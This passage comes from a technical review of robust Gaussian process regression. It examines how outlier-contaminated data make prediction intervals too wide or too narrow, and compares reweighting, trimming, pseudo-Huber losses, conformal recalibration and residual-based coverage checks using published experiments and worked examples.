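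The same weights can make the interval too narrow when the data contain no corrupted readings. With the default setting, c is then 1.96 noise standard deviations, and clean readings in the tails lose a good part of their weight. The estimated standard deviation is 14% too low, and a 95% interval contains 91% of new readings. Rooijakkers and colleagues saw no loss on clean synthetic data, where their method scored −0.95 against −0.94 for the ordinary model. The bias would hardly have shown up in that comparison, because a standard deviation 14% too low changes the density score by only 0.025, less than the variation of 0.04 between their runs. The bias may also be smaller in practice, because their weights depend on each reading's distance from a prediction based on the other outputs. That prediction is less exact than the true curve, which makes c larger.

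For data that arrive in time order, Laplante and colleagues measure each reading's distance from the model's forecast based on earlier readings, and set c to the standard deviation of that forecast. This addresses two serious weaknesses of the original method, since the analyst no longer has to guess a contamination rate and a poorly chosen prior mean does less harm. For readings of a sine wave with an amplitude of 3, the original rule gave c = 3.7 even with the true share of outliers supplied, because distances from a constant mean include the swing of the wave. On the Dow Jones data, they used the average of two days as the prior mean. This happened to lie near the values during the crash, so the original method gave the crash readings high weight and did worse than an ordinary GP.

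Laplante and colleagues simulated 200 readings with 5% outliers and plotted coverage on uncontaminated data. Their version's coverage was close to nominal, while the original method's was unreliable, even though they had given it an advantage by fitting its hyperparameters on data without the outliers. Their large test is less informative about interval width. It used 46,800 readings of index futures with an artificial crash, and at uncorrupted points near the crash the density score (lower is better) was 13.9 for the ordinary GP and −0.62 for the new version. Intervals would have to be millions of times too wide to produce that gap, so the ordinary GP must have followed the crash and missed the true values, as it does with other blocks of outliers. The test therefore shows that the new version protects against misplaced intervals, which are a different problem from over-wide ones. The new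 version took 9.4 seconds, against 8.0 for the ordinary GP and about 29 for three Student-t methods with similar accuracy.

### Deleting the suspect readings

Deleting outliers, apparently the simplest repair, can leave the interval either too wide or too narrow. In the running example, with the latent function known, we can delete every reading more than three fitted standard deviations from the curve, refit, and repeat. The fitted standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.17, 0.115 and 0.104, then settles near 0.10. One round is not enough because the outliers inflate the standard deviation used to detect them.

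Li, Li and Shao (2020) designed the procedure in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression Based on Iterative Trimming* to address this difficulty. It first fits a GP to all the data and divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation. It then refits on the 83% of readings with the smallest scaled residuals, then on the 67% with the smallest, and then twice more on the half with the smallest. Each round selects from the full data set, so a reading dropped by mistake can return. Finally, the procedure restores all readings within 2.24 corrected standard deviations of the curve and fits once more.

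A sample that has lost its largest errors looks less noisy than it is, so an interval based on it is too narrow unless the noise estimate is corrected. The middle half of a set of Gaussian errors has a standard deviation 2.65 times smaller than that of the whole set, so Li and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of that half by 2.65. After the final fit they multiply by 1.08. In the running example, the best half of the readings has a standard deviation of 0.042, and an interval based on that figure would contain only 59% of clean readings. The correction raises the standard deviation to 0.111, and the final fit gives about 0.105, for a half-width of 0.205.

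Li and colleagues tested the procedure on errors of this kind, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, at contamination rates of 5%, 15% and 45%. They report that it usually predicted the curve better than an ordinary or a Student-t GP. They measured only the error of the curve and the computing time, which was 3.5 to 5 times that of a standard GP, so they did not test the interval that their correction should protect. They warn that the early rounds can fail when outliers hide one another or make good readings look bad, and that bad readings near the edge of the data can bias the result.

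De Boi and Van Soom did measure coverage after deletion. They compared several deletion rules on the simulations described earlier, with 40 readings and a true noise variance of 0.0025. One rule, their own version of a published method called Forgetting to Improve with the same objective, repeatedly removes the reading whose deletion most reduces the model's total predictive variance in the region of interest. It stops when no deletion reduces that variance further. The other rules are statistical tests. One predicts each reading from all the others and deletes it if it lies more than about 3.2 standard deviations from the prediction. The group test does the same for runs of neighbouring readings. The table shows the results with three shifted readings.

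| Deletion rule | Readings kept | Fitted noise variance | Coverage | Bad readings deleted | Good readings deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce predictive variance | 12.2 | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 85% | 68% |
| Test single readings | 37.5 | 0.0031 | 0.94 | 65% | 1.4% |
| Test groups | 37.0 | 0.0025 | 0.94 | 95% | 0.3% |

About 70% of the variance-reducing rule's first deletions were bad readings, and when it had removed as many readings as there were bad ones, the typical noise estimate was within 2% of the truth. But it kept deleting, because a good reading far from the curve also raises the noise estimate, so removing it narrows the interval too. The final noise variance was about 250 times too small, and coverage was between 9% and 14% in all three experiments. Keeping only the 30% of Gaussian errors closest to zero would by itself make the variance about 20 times too small.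 The rest of the shrinkage probably comes from refitting after each deletion, which favours readings that happen to lie almost exactly on one smooth curve.

Once the bad readings are gone, few others look surprising, so the tests stop deleting. Coverage stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 in the main experiments. On data with no bad readings, the tests deleted at least one reading in 7% to 9% of data sets, more often than the intended 5%, but deleted fewer than 1% of readings on average.

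A test of single readings misses more bad readings when neighbouring ones agree with one another. When four neighbouring readings were shifted together, it found 68% of them and the group test found 90%. With five, it found half and the group test found 78%. The tests also need an estimate of the noise level that the bad readings have not inflated. De Boi and Van Soom estimated it from the region where they wanted predictions, and when they placed the shifted readings inside that region, the estimate was about six times its usual value. Every test then missed the bad readings, and the fitted curve's mean squared error was about twenty times that of a model fitted without them.

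### A loss that grows linearly

Mukangango and colleagues keep every reading and change the leave-one-out criterion. For a held-out reading with residual r and predicted variance v, their loss is

2δ² (√(1 + r²/(δ²v)) − 1) + log v

For small residuals, the first term is close to r²/v, as in the standard criterion. Beyond about δ standard deviations, it grows in proportion to |r|, so one extreme reading has less influence on the fit. This is a form of the pseudo-Huber loss, with δ = 3.

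The variance that minimises this loss follows from setting its derivative to zero, which gives

v = average of r² / √(1 + r²/(δ²v))

This is an average of squared residuals in which the large ones count for less. In the running example, with the latent function known, δ = 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.23 and an interval half-width of 0.45. The squared-error criterion gives a standard deviation of 0.33 and the true value is 0.1, so the new loss removes less than half of the excess. A reading ten standard deviations out still has a large effect, although it falls in the linear range of the loss.

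A smaller threshold reduces the variance further. When δ is small, the loss is nearly 2δ|r|/√v + log v, and the best standard deviation is δ times the average absolute residual, so the estimate shrinks to zero along with δ. This happens because the linear penalty adds little loss for large residuals, while the log v term favors a small variance. In the running example, the average absolute residual is 0.15. The exact solution for δ = 0.5 is a standard deviation of 0.07, and the resulting interval contains about 84% of clean readings. This contradicts Mukangango and colleagues, who write that very small values of δ encourage an overestimate of the variance.

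An intermediate threshold of about 0.75 gives the correct 0.1 here, but it would be a poor general choice because on clean data it makes the estimated standard deviation little more than half its true value. With δ = 3 and clean data, the estimate is 7% too low and a 95% interval contains 93% of readings, which is a small error.

In the published experiments, the loss chooses the smoothness of the kernel, while the closed form sets the overall scale through the signal variance. Mukangango and colleagues also tried down-sampling, which repeatedly draws some of each point's nearest neighbours, makes a prediction from each draw and takes the median. If each draw contains fewer than half of the neighbours, most draws leave out any given bad value, so that value has little effect on the median. The table gives the full width and the coverage of the intervals on the surfaces with doubled values.

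| Method | Width, smoothness 0.1 | Width, 0.5 | Width, 1.0 | Coverage, 0.1 | Coverage, 0.5 | Coverage, 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loss, clean data | 2.31 | 0.344 | 0.034 | 0.94 | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| Standard loss | 2.96 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Pseudo-Huber loss | 2.70 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.98 |
| Standard loss, down-sampling | 2.74 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.988 |
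| Both | 2.78 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.976 |

On the two smoother surfaces, the repairs cut the width by factors of about two to four, but the best result on the smoothest surface is still 14 times as wide as the interval from clean data. Part of the remaining width is warranted because the prediction error is 0.059 with down-sampling, compared with 0.009 on clean data. A calibrated Gaussian interval for an error of 0.059 would be 0.23 wide, and the actual interval is twice that. With the standard loss, the interval is 2.5 times the calibrated width for its errors. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from better predictions. Coverage stays above 97% throughout.

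On the ozone readings, the pseudo-Huber loss reduced the interval width from 4.95 to 1.32 while coverage stayed at 98%. The prediction error fell only from 0.54 to 0.49, far above the 0.034 on the original data, so the narrowing came almost entirely from the variance. Down-sampling with the standard loss gave a width of 1.51 and coverage of 93.6%. The pseudo-Huber results on the original ozone data are unreliable. The median error is 0.025 and the half-width about 0.017, so fewer than half of the test values should lie inside a typical interval, yet the reported coverage is 96.8%.

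### When the extremes are real

Every method here identifies outliers by how far a reading lies from the model's prediction. Kuss and colleagues say that an observation can only be an outlier relative to a given model. A correct reading of an effect missing from the model looks the same as a reading from a broken sensor.

In De Boi and Van Soom's experiment with a partly oscillating function, the tests deleted between 64% and 81% of the readings on the oscillating stretch, although all of them were correct. The experiment measured coverage on the smooth stretch, which was then close to nominal. Someone who wanted predictions on the oscillating stretch would have lost most of the evidence that the function oscillates.

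The flash crash is a less artificial case. Altamirano and colleagues think it reasonable to treat the crash prices as outliers because the index did not reflect the state of the economy for a few minutes. This is sound for estimating the index's underlying value. But people who sold during those minutes got the crash prices, and a model of trading losses that ignored those prices would be wrong about the days that matter most.

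The same difficulty arises when Mukangango and colleagues use a robust method on ozone data to allow for future outliers that climate change might cause. Those outliers would be real episodes of high ozone, and a method designed to discount extreme readings would give them little weight just as they became more common.

Some robust methods can accommodate this. Altamirano and colleagues suggest a weight function that discounts deviations in one direction only, so an analyst could ignore a sensor's false low readings and keep the high ones. The mixture model estimates how often extreme readings occur and how large they are, so an analyst who later decides that the extremes matter can still use the ±0.67 interval. A model fitted to trimmed data does not include these estimates. If a tenth of future readings are real extremes like those in the running example, an interval of ±0.196 misses 84%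 of those extremes.

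## The view that intervals should be recalibrated on residuals

Robust models require an assumption about how readings go wrong, and their intervals are less accurate when that assumption is poor. Recalibration avoids this by leaving the fitted GP unchanged, including its inflated noise variance. The analyst sets the interval's width from the GP's errors on readings it was not fitted to. If the GP's own interval is 3.3 times too wide, the analyst should be able to see this from the residuals, unless some of those readings are corrupted.

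### Conformal prediction step by step

The main recalibration method is conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in a 2005 book. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the analyst fits the model on part of the data and keeps n readings back for calibration. Each calibration reading gets a score, usually its absolute residual |y − m(x)|. The analyst then takes the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the permitted miss rate. The interval for a new reading is the prediction plus or minus that score. With 99 calibration readings and a 5% miss rate, the half-width is the 95th smallest score.

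The guarantee comes from ranking the new reading's score with the other 99. If the 100 readings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The new reading falls inside the interval exactly when its score is among the 95 smallest, which happens with probability 95%. The errors need not be Gaussian and the model need not be good, although a bad model makes the interval wide. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration readings, and with 19 the half-width is the largest score.

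The guarantee holds on average over inputs and calibration sets, so coverage at a particular input may be below 95%. It also applies only to new readings of the same kind as the calibration readings. Corrupted calibration readings therefore don't invalidate the guarantee if the next reading is equally likely to be corrupted, but they break exchangeability if the target is a clean value.

When data are scarce, holding readings back for recalibration leaves few to fit the model. Leave-one-out residuals use every reading, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that they work well in practice because they have nearly the same distribution as errors on new data. But a plain interval built from them has no assumption-free coverage guarantee, and in some cases its coverage is very poor.

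### Leave-one-out scores for a Gaussian process

Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, uses all the data and recovers the guarantee by treating the new reading like the others. For a candidate value y₀ at the new input, the method adds the pair (x₀, y₀) to the training data and computes a leave-one-out score for all n + 1 points. It keeps y₀ if more than a fraction α of these points have scores at least as large as the new point's. The candidates it keeps form the prediction interval.

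The GP formulas make it unnecessary to try every candidate value of y₀. The leave-one-out residual rᵢ and variance vᵢ at each of the n + 1 points come from the closed forms given earlier, with K + σ²I in place of C and y₀ as the last reading. Since y₀ enters each residual linearly, each score has the form |aᵢ + bᵢy₀|. The order of the new point's score and any other point's score can change at no more than two values of y₀, so the algorithm only has to check a finite list of values and the gaps between them.

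Papadopoulos divides each absolute residual by vᵢ^(1/γ), where vᵢ is the predictive variance. With γ = 2, the divisor is the predictive standard deviation, and the interval is wider where the GP is less certain. With infinite γ, the divisor is 1 and the residual is unchanged. The hyperparameters are fitted to the training data alone, which departs slightly from the proof's requirement that training and test points be treated equally.

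If outliers multiply every predictive standard deviation by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks all the scores by that factor. Multiplying by the standard deviation to form the interval then widens it by the same factor, so the inflation cancels. This applies exactly to an inflated signal variance in a noise-free GP. For noise-free GPs, *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) proposes a recalibration method that keeps the predicted mean and fits a bell curve with adjustable tails to the standardised leave-one-out residuals. With 150 evaluations of a standard test function, the method improved calibration on 1,500 new points without making the predictions less accurate. The evaluations were exact, so the experiment did not test corrupted values.

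Recalibration corrects an inflated noise variance less well, because the inflation widens the interval by a large factor near the data and hardly at all far away. In the running example, the refitted GP's 90% half-width is 0.54 among plentiful readings and 1.73 far from any reading. If nearly all the calibration residuals come from the well-sampled region, recalibration multiplies both by about 0.43. The half-width far from the data becomes 0.74, but covering 90% of clean readings there takes 1.65, so the interval contains only 54% of them. Inputs far from the data are rare if new inputs resemble the old ones, so the average coverage can still be right.

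### An experiment with one reading in ten corrupted

Papadopoulos tested the method on data with the same mixture of noise as the running example. The functions came from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, length scale 1 and signal variance 1. Each of the ten data sets had 500 training and 1,000 test readings, and both methods used hyperparameters that maximised the marginal likelihood. The table gives full interval widths for the version with γ = 2. The clean column comes from a separate test without outliers, in which the GP had the true hyperparameters.

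| Nominal level | Width, GP on clean data | Width, GP | Width, conformal | Missed, GP | Missed, conformal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| 95% | 1.45 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1.91 | 2.87 | 3.87 | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The conformal miss rates are close to the nominal 10%, 5% and 1%. The ordinary GP's interval is a little too wide at 90%, about right at 95% and much too narrow at 99%, as in the running example with the contaminated target. Conformal prediction narrows the 90% interval by 6% and widens the 99% interval by 35%.

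None of the conformal intervals is close to the clean width, for two reasons. Outliers make the fitted curve less accurate, so even an interval for clean readings would have to be wider. Each test reading also had a one in ten chance of corruption, so the miss rates include corrupted readings and the method had to allow for outliers. Papadopoulos did not measure coverage of clean readings separately.

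The outliers also affect the ordinary GP less here than in the running example, widening its 95% intervals by about 50%. Noise alone would give a clean width of only 0.39, so most of the 1.45 is uncertainty about the function.

Real data without added outliers showed the same pattern. On 167 measurements of a servo mechanism's response time, the GP's 99% interval missed 4.7% of readings and the conformal one missed 0.7%, but the width rose from 2.90 to 6.70. Each fit had only about 150 training readings, so a 99% interval has to reach the largest leave-one-out score, and one bad reading can set the width for every prediction.

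### When the permitted miss rate falls below the contamination rate

For clean readings, the result depends on how the permitted miss rate compares with the share of corrupted readings. In the running example, suppose again that the model has learned the latent function exactly and that there are many calibration readings, a tenth of them corrupted.

| Nominal level | Half-width needed for clean readings | Refitted GP | Conformal | Clean readings inside the conformal interval |
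| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 98% |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.67 | practically all |
| 99% | 0.26 | 0.85 | 1.64 | practically all |

Recalibration removes nearly all of the excess width at 80% and most of it at 90%, but at 95% it leaves the interval slightly wider than before. A 95% interval may miss 5% of the calibration readings, but 10% of them are corrupted, so even if every miss is a corrupted reading, the interval still has to contain half of the corrupted ones. The corrupted errors have standard deviation 1, and half of them are smaller than 0.67 in magnitude, so the half-width is about 0.67. It hardly depends on the size of the clean errors, and would be the same if the clean noise were ten times smaller.

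The width also becomes less stable. With 99 calibration readings, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and on average about ten of the readings are corrupted. The half-width then typically falls between 0.36 and 1.08, depending on which corrupted errors are in the set.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, derive exactly how much corrupted calibration readings can widen an interval. If a share δ of the readings is corrupted in any way, and δ is below the permitted miss rate α, the half-width can rise at most to the value that contains a share (1 − α)/(1 − δ) of the clean errors. For a 90% interval and Gaussian clean errors, the half-width without contamination is 1.64 standard deviations. It can rise to 1.94 with 5% contamination, 2.54 with 9% and 3.26 with 9.9%. Once δ reaches α, the half-width has no upper limit, because the threshold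 can then fall on a corrupted reading, which may be arbitrarily large.

The opposite error is small. Corrupted readings with unusually small residuals can narrow a 90% interval only to 1.60 standard deviations at 9% contamination.

The running example is at the breakdown point for a 90% interval, yet its half-width is only 0.23. Its corrupted errors are centred on zero, and about 18% of them are smaller in size than 0.23, so they do not use up all the misses that a 90% interval permits. When Zhang and colleagues added shifted, noisier or heavy-tailed readings to real measurements of abalone (a shellfish), the interval's length also mostly changed by less than in their extreme reference case, though it often changed sharply as contamination approached 10%.

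A rough calculation for the surfaces with a tenth of their values doubled suggests what recalibration might do in a full GP. It assumes, as before, that each prediction on the smoothest surface is the average of its four neighbours. Mukangango and colleagues measured a half-width of about 1.03 on that surface. Recalibrating on leave-one-out residuals would reduce it to about 0.72, but a half-width of 0.42 would contain 95% of the clean test values. The remaining excess comes from the doubled readings' own residuals, which reflect errors that clean test values never have.

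### Evidence on contaminated and mislabelled calibration data

Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, give a formula for the over-coverage. Let F₁(q) be the share of clean scores below the threshold q and F₂(q) the share of corrupted scores below it. With a contamination rate ε and a large calibration set, coverage of clean readings is

1 − α + ε (F₁(q) − F₂(q))

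For the 90% interval in the running example, F₁ is 0.98 and F₂ is 0.18, so coverage is 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.98, as in the table. The formula gives over-coverage of at most ε whenever corrupted readings tend to have larger residuals than clean ones. Clarkson and colleagues' regression example, like the running one, has two Gaussian error distributions. They fitted a linear model to 1,000 contaminated readings and tested it on 1,000 clean ones, aiming for 90% coverage. With a fifth of the readings corrupted, coverage changed from too low to too high at about the point where the corrupted errors became larger than the clean ones.

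Label noise, meaning inaccurate recorded answers for some or all calibration cases, has much the same effect. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reports regression simulations with 8,000 noisy training readings, 2,000 noisy calibration readings and 5,000 clean test values. Noise that spread the readings out, whether symmetric, skewed or heavy-tailed, made the intervals too wide and the coverage too high. Noise that pulled readings towards their average made the intervals too narrow and the coverage too low. Noise that was always positive also made coverage too low, because it shifted the predictions.

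Einbinder and colleagues conclude that correcting for label noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases. That is reasonable if the only concern is that intervals miss too often. But they also report that calibrating on noisy labels usually makes intervals larger, so their conclusion does not help someone whose intervals are too wide.

Inflated thresholds also make it harder to detect outliers. A conformal test gives a new reading a p-value roughly equal to the share of calibration scores at least as large as the reading's own score. In the running example, a reading that is 0.6 off, or six clean standard deviations, has a p-value of about 0.055, so a test at the 5% level does not flag it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports this loss of power in experiments, along with a false-alarm rate well below the nominal one.

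### Corrections

A correction that guarantees coverage of clean readings makes the interval even wider. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule by Barber and colleagues that lowers the permitted miss rate from α to α(1 − δ). In the running example, this replaces a 95% interval with a 95.5% one and increases the half-width from 0.67 to 0.76. The adjustment is needed because corrupted readings may have very small residuals, which would make the model appear more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues prove that no smaller adjustment guarantees this coverage under every kind of contamination.

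To narrow the interval, the analyst has to assume something about the outliers, and the simplest assumption is that they all lie outside the correct interval. A 95% interval for clean readings would then miss the 10% of calibration readings that are corrupted and 5% of the other 90%, or 14.5% in total. Setting the permitted miss rate to 14.5% gives an interval with a half-width of 0.18, which contains 93% of clean readings. But if the calibration data had no corrupted readings, the same setting would give a half-width of 0.15 and the interval would contain only 85.5% of clean readings, so the method needs a good estimate of the contamination rate.

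Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, use more detailed knowledge of the noise. For a given threshold, they tabulate how often the interval contains each possible value, grouped by the noisy label. Noise blurs this table in a known way, so they can undo the blur, estimate coverage of the true labels, and lower the threshold until that estimate reaches 90%. They tested the method on neural networks that predict a person's age from medical images, adding Gaussian noise with a fifth of the ages' standard deviation to the calibration labels.

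| Calibration | Chest X-rays: length | Chest X-rays: coverage | Bone age: length | Bone age: coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labels | 0.58 | 90.0% | 0.66 | 90.1% |
| Noisy labels | 0.95 | 96.1% | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| Noisy labels, corrected | 0.67 | 90.6% | 0.74 | 90.1% |

The noisy labels lengthened the intervals by 64% and 42%, and the correction removed most of the increase. The method tolerates a moderate error in the assumed noise level. Overestimating the noise by a quarter lowered coverage on the chest X-rays to 88.5%.

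Clarkson and colleagues make a similar correction for classification when the probabilities of one label being swapped for another are known. On simulated data with 20% label noise and a 90% coverage target, their correction reduced coverage from 95–99% to about 92% and produced smaller prediction sets. They left regression to future work.

Scattered outliers make the Cohen method harder to use, because it needs the full distribution of the added error, including the contamination rate. Cohen and colleagues estimate the noise from the model's smallest predicted variances, assuming one Gaussian for every label. With a GP, this estimate would be the inflated 0.33 in the running example. The mixture models in the previous section estimate the two distributions, but an analyst who has fitted one can read the clean interval directly from it, without the Cohen method.

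Another common repair is to delete suspicious calibration readings before recalibrating. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, shows that deletion works only if the rule removes corrupted readings much more often than clean ones and does not change the spread of the clean residuals. In one simulation with 20% contamination, the corrupted readings had unusual inputs and small residuals. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 87.1% of clean readings instead of the intended 90%, and deleting points with unusual inputs raised this to 89.5%. When only the responses were corrupted, coverage was 99.98%, and deleting by input could not help because the inputs looked normal. Outliers in GP training data usually have corrupted responses and normal inputs.

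Deleting calibration points with large residuals can catch outliers, but the result depends on the cutoff. In the running example, discarding residuals above 0.3 gives a 95% half-width of 0.20, almost exactly right. A cutoff of 0.2 also removes clean readings and gives a half-width of 0.17, so the interval contains only 91% of clean readings. A cutoff of three times the refitted GP's noise standard deviation, or 0.99, gives a half-width of 0.29. Choosing a good cutoff requires knowing the noise level of clean readings, which is what the analyst was trying to find.

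Calibrating on a small set of verified readings avoids these assumptions. Someone could check 19 thermometers by hand and use only their readings for calibration, while still fitting the GP to the contaminated data. If the fitted curve is accurate, the largest of the 19 residuals is typically about 0.21, close to the correct 0.196. Coverage averages 95% over possible sets of 19, but it is below 89% in one set out of ten. With 99 verified readings, it is below about 92% in one set out of ten. The verified thermometers must be spread over the wall in the same way as the places to be predicted, or the residuals will come from the wrong part of it.

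## Whether checks against residuals reveal over-wide intervals

In the running example, the refitted interval contains 94.8% of recorded readings and practically every clean one. The first figure supports accepting the extra width and the second supports repairing the model, so coverage at one level cannot settle which to do. Other checks on the same residuals do show the excess width, and some still work when the test readings include outliers.

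### The residual minus the half-width

Subtracting the half-width of a test reading's interval from its absolute residual gives a positive number if the reading lies outside the interval. If the reading lies inside, the result is negative and its size is the distance to the nearer edge. The residuals have to come from readings outside the training set or from leave-one-out predictions, because a fitted curve bends towards its training values, which makes their residuals too small.

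Subtracting the half-width of a correct 95% interval from the absolute residual gives a negative value for 95% of readings, so the size of the negative values matters more than their number. On clean test readings from the running example, the median absolute residual is 0.067, so the median difference is −0.13 with the correct half-width of 0.196 and −0.58 with the refitted one of 0.65. Dividing the absolute residual by the half-width instead makes the comparison independent of units. Half of these ratios are below 34% when the interval is correct and the errors are Gaussian, compared with 10% for the refitted interval.

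In the plotted example described earlier, Mukangango and colleagues subtracted the full width of the interval instead of half. With correct Gaussian intervals, a residual exceeds the full width about once in 11,000 readings, so nearly all misses go unnoticed in the plot. Subtracting the full width also makes correct intervals look too wide, because the typical difference becomes −3.2 standard deviations instead of −1.3.

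Their tables also list full widths, under the heading "CI Size", so the figures need to be halved before they are compared with residuals. For the surface with smoothness 0.5 and clean training data, the listed width is 0.344. A test value with a residual of 0.25 lies 0.078 outside its interval, but subtracting the full width from the residual gives −0.094, which wrongly suggests that the value is well inside.

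### Why "at least 95% inside" is a poor test

Many evaluations accept intervals whose empirical coverage is at least the nominal level. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls this conservative validity, as opposed to exact validity, which requires coverage to equal the nominal level. Any interval that is wide enough passes the conservative test. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark for numerical forecasts by language models, notes that an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage. Both papers therefore score width as well.

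Over-coverage is evidence that the intervals are too wide if it is larger than the sampling error. If the true coverage is p and the n test readings are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.7 percentage points for p = 0.95 and n = 1,000. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 readings with Gaussian errors when the interval is too wide by a given factor.

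| Half-width relative to the correct one | Coverage | Expected misses in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 50 |
| 1.07 | 96.4% | 36 |
| 1.25 | 98.6% | 14 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 3 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.1 |
| 3.3 | practically 100% | 0 |

Coverage is sensitive to a small excess in width, since an interval only 7% too wide already has coverage two standard errors above 95%. It is nearly useless for measuring a large excess, because coverage is close to 100% for any interval at least twice the correct width. An analyst who would reject a model with 90% coverage should also reject one with 99.9%, which is about as far from the nominal level.

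Small test sets give much weaker evidence. Correct 95% intervals contain all of 20 independent readings 36% of the time, and the chance of no misses falls below 5% only at 59 readings. Test readings are often not independent, because predictions at neighbouring inputs share the error of the fitted curve. If 1,000 readings came in groups of ten that were always hit or missed together, the standard error of the measured coverage would be 2.2 percentage points instead of 0.7.

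Average coverage can also be right when the interval is wrong everywhere. Suppose scattered outliers have inflated the noise variance, and the fitted curve has also followed a cluster of bad readings. The interval might then contain practically all clean values in nine-tenths of the input range and only half of them in the rest, which averages to 95%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) checks for such failures in time series by reporting the worst coverage error over windows of 100 and 250 consecutive forecasts. Even a correct 95% interval typically has a coverage error of about four percentage points in the worst of ten separate windows of 100 readings.

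Repeated measurements allow a more exact local check. Eskildsen, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data*, predicted the fructose content of sugar solutions from the light the solutions scatter, and used GPs to model the prediction errors. They had 75 test measurements for each of 37 mixtures, so they could compare a histogram of each mixture's actual errors with the distribution the GPs predicted for it.

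The predicted variances roughly followed the observed ones. Much of the scatter between them is unavoidable because the 75 measurements came from only 25 wells, and a variance estimated from 25 independent values has a standard error of about 29%. An interval 3.3 times too wide would mean a variance 11 times too large, which would still be obvious. The histograms also distinguish a misplaced centre from excessive spread. Eskildsen's group warns that a noise estimate based on mean squared errors mixes the two, because it counts systematic error as random scatter.

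### Coverage at several levels

Checking only the 95% interval ignores most of the information in the residuals. The next table gives the coverage of two Gaussian models in the running example, again with the latent function known. The wide model uses the refitted standard deviation of 0.33, and the narrow model uses the clean standard deviation of 0.1.

| Nominal level | Wide, clean test | Wide, contaminated test | Narrow, clean test | Narrow, contaminated test |
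| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 97% | 89% | 50% | 46% |
| 80% | practically 100% | 93% | 80% | 73% |
| 95% | practically 100% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 96% | 99% | 91% |

On contaminated test readings, the wide model passes the coverage check at 95% but fails badly at 50%, where its interval contains 89% of readings. Only the 95% interval has to include some outliers to reach its stated coverage, so the 50% check reveals the excess width even when the test set has not been cleaned. On the same readings, the narrow model is nearly right at 50%, but its 99% interval contains too few readings because a tenth of them are corrupted.

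Papadopoulos's experiment showed the start of this pattern in a GP that had to learn its function, since the ordinary GP's coverage was almost exactly right only at 95%. The experiment did not include lower levels, which would have been more informative. A conformal interval is designed to have about the right coverage of readings like its calibration data, so its coverage at that one level does not show how well the underlying model fits.

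A histogram can show coverage at every level at once. Papritz (2024), in *Tutorial and Manual for Geostatistical Analyses with the R package georob*, recommends the probability integral transform, which is the probability that the model assigned to values below the observed one. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if coverage is right at every level, and over-wide intervals push them towards the middle. For the wide model on clean readings, 32% of them fall between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 10% for a correct model.

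### The median standardised residual

Geostatisticians often divide each squared leave-one-out residual by its predicted variance, r²/v, and check that the average is close to 1. Outliers can make this check useless, because refitting the model adjusts its variance to the corrupted residuals, so it passes even though its intervals are too wide.

The median of r²/v is a better guide to over-wide intervals than the average. If the errors are Gaussian and the variances are right, r²/v is the square of a standard Gaussian variable, and its median is 0.6745² = 0.455. In the running example, the wide model has a median of 0.042 on clean test readings and 0.052 on contaminated ones, both far below 0.455, although the average on the contaminated readings is exactly 1. The narrow model has medians of 0.455 on clean readings and 0.57 on contaminated ones.

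The main evidence from real measurements comes from soil surveys. Geostatisticians commonly estimate the kernel and the noise variance from a variogram, which plots half the average squared difference between readings against the distance between them. One bad reading appears in many pairs, and squaring enlarges its effect, so a few outliers can raise the whole curve. Lark (2000), in *A comparison of some robust estimators of the variogram*, fitted standard and robust variograms to soil data and compared the predicted variances with the actual squared errors at separate validation sites. In most cases the standard variogram appeared to overstate the error. The robust variograms sometimes understated it, and sometimes their predictions did not differ significantly from the actual error. Cross-validation on the original data gave similar results, so the check does not always need a new survey.

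*Spatio-temporal variability of some metal concentrations in the soil of eastern England* (Lark, Bellamy and Rawlins, 2006) shows how differently the mean and the median can behave. The study mapped cobalt from two surveys. The first had 623 sites on a 5-kilometre grid, and the second combined a partial resampling of that grid with a much denser survey. The study compared the standard variogram, which averages squared differences, with three robust alternatives. One averages the square roots of the absolute differences and then undoes the transformation, one uses the median difference, and one, called Qₙ, uses the lower quartile of the gaps between differences.

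| Variogram estimate | Mean r²/v, first survey | Median r²/v, first survey | Mean r²/v, second survey | Median r²/v, second survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.945 | 0.180 | 1.26 | 0.331 |
| Average square root | 2.70 | 0.450 | 1.89 | 0.488 |
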